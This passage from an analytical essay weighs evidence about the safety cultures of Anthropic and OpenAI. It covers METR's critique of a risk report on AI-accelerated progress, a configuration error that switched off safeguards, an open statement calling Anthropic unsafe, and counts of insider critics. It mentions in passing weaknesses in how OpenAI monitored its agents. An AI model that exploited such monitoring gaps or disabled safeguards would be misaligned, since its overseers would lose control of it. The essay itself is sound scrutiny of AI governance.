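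That criticism is more useful than a resignation essay. It concerns a particular document, and it comes from people who don't work at Anthropic, had seen the data and depend on the company's goodwill to see more, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. But outsiders can't repeat the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic would also have had a motive to hide the evidence if it was embarrassing.

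Anthropic later disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure came in an amended filing on November 10, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, which under US law requires it to describe the risks to investors. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing supports METR on the direction of change, but it doesn't prove that the August report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it.

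A report might be understated because its writers disagreed with METR about how to measure progress, used older data or softened the conclusion under pressure. Only softening under pressure would show a poor safety culture, and outsiders could learn of it only from employees or drafts of the report. None of Anthropic's public critics appears to have described how the report was written.

Anthropic has also admitted that a configuration error switched off some of its safeguards, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic is a reliable source for this, since companies seldom invent their own mistakes. One error is weak evidence about the company's habits, because careful organizations make mistakes too. It would help to know how long the safeguards were off, who noticed, and what the company changed afterwards.

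### The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company"

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

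According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Agreement among people with such opposed motives would be impressive if they also had separate access to the facts, but there is little sign that they did. Three of the best-known signers, Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, are professors, not Anthropic employees. Most signers were probably judging from Anthropic's public warnings and published policy, so the 1,000 signatures should count as one source of information about the facts.

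The signers' motives may also be less opposed than they seem. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop, and an accelerationist may resent its calls for regulation, but both gain if the company loses its reputation for being careful. They may also mean different things by signing, since one may think Anthropic is dangerous and the other may think it is hypocritical.

The number of signers with inside access matters more than the total. Suppose ten of the 1,000 had worked at Anthropic. An outsider could learn more by asking those ten what they had seen than from the other 990 names. Former employees who refused to sign would be worth asking too. The signatures are still good evidence that many informed people outside the company no longer accept its claim to be the careful one.

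| Claim about Anthropic | Independent routes | Likely selection | Outside check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races because it distrusts its rivals | Coxon; Zarkesh; the company's own statements | Critics, but the company agrees | Published documents | High |
| Its August risk report understated acceleration | METR | METR saw what Anthropic allowed | The November filing supports the direction | Fairly high |
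| Its staff understand the danger and are sincere | Coxon; Zarkesh | Two people who care a great deal about the subject | None | Moderate for their own teams, low for the company |
| It silences or ignores objections | No specific public account | Current staff have a great deal to lose | None | Unknown |
| It is "not a safe AI company" | Mostly one set of public documents | Signers who already agreed | Depends on the standard of safety | A judgment, not a fact to confirm |

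### Why counting critics can't rank the two companies

After Robinson resigned, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, described him as joining "a growing chorus" of employees. That description may tempt readers to compare OpenAI and Anthropic by how many of their employees speak out.

Six insiders criticized OpenAI in 2026: Robinson, Korbak, Wang, Balesni, Coxon and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February over the company's advertising plans. Three criticized Anthropic: Coxon, Zarkesh and Sharma. OpenAI had twice as many critics, but it also had almost twice as many employees, according to LinkedIn figures from July. That is one critic for every 1,750 people at OpenAI and one for every 1,860 at Anthropic, which is practically the same rate.

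The result changes again with small decisions about whom to count. Korbak, Wang and Balesni might still be working quietly at OpenAI if it hadn't fired them. Without them, OpenAI has one critic for every 3,500 employees, about half of Anthropic's rate. Other people could be added to either list. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Chloé Bakalar left less than a year after joining, and mentions that Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, also left. Counting all three as critics would put OpenAI well ahead again, although leaving a job isn't a statement about safety.

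Employees at the two companies also don't have the same freedom to speak. OpenAI bound departing employees with secret agreements for years, and its staff have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its own safety rules. Nobody has measured how much any of this changes the rate at which employees speak out at either company. Staff at both also stand to gain from a stock market listing, which gives critics a reason to stay quiet until they can sell their shares.

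Employees' expectations may distort the comparison most. People who join a company because it promises to be careful will judge it more strictly than people who joined for an interesting job. Suppose two companies behave identically. One has 5,000 employees, 60% of whom consider its conduct careless, and the other has 10,000, 15% of whom do. If one critic in 500 speaks, the public will hear from six people at the smaller company and three at the larger one. The smaller company will look worse because it hired more demanding people. If Coxon was right that Anthropic's employees understand the stakes better than OpenAI's do, the same distortion could affect comparisons of those two companies.

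METR's findings can't be used to rank the companies either, because it examined different things at each. At OpenAI it found weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents, and at Anthropic it found that a report had understated the pace of progress. A company could do badly in one area and well in the other. For a fair comparison, the same assessors would need to run the same tests at both companies and ask randomly chosen employees at each the same confidential questions. Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, so the shared tests are possible if both companies keep to their plans. The staff survey would need a separate agreement, because access to models and logs doesn't include a list of employees or permission to question them in private.
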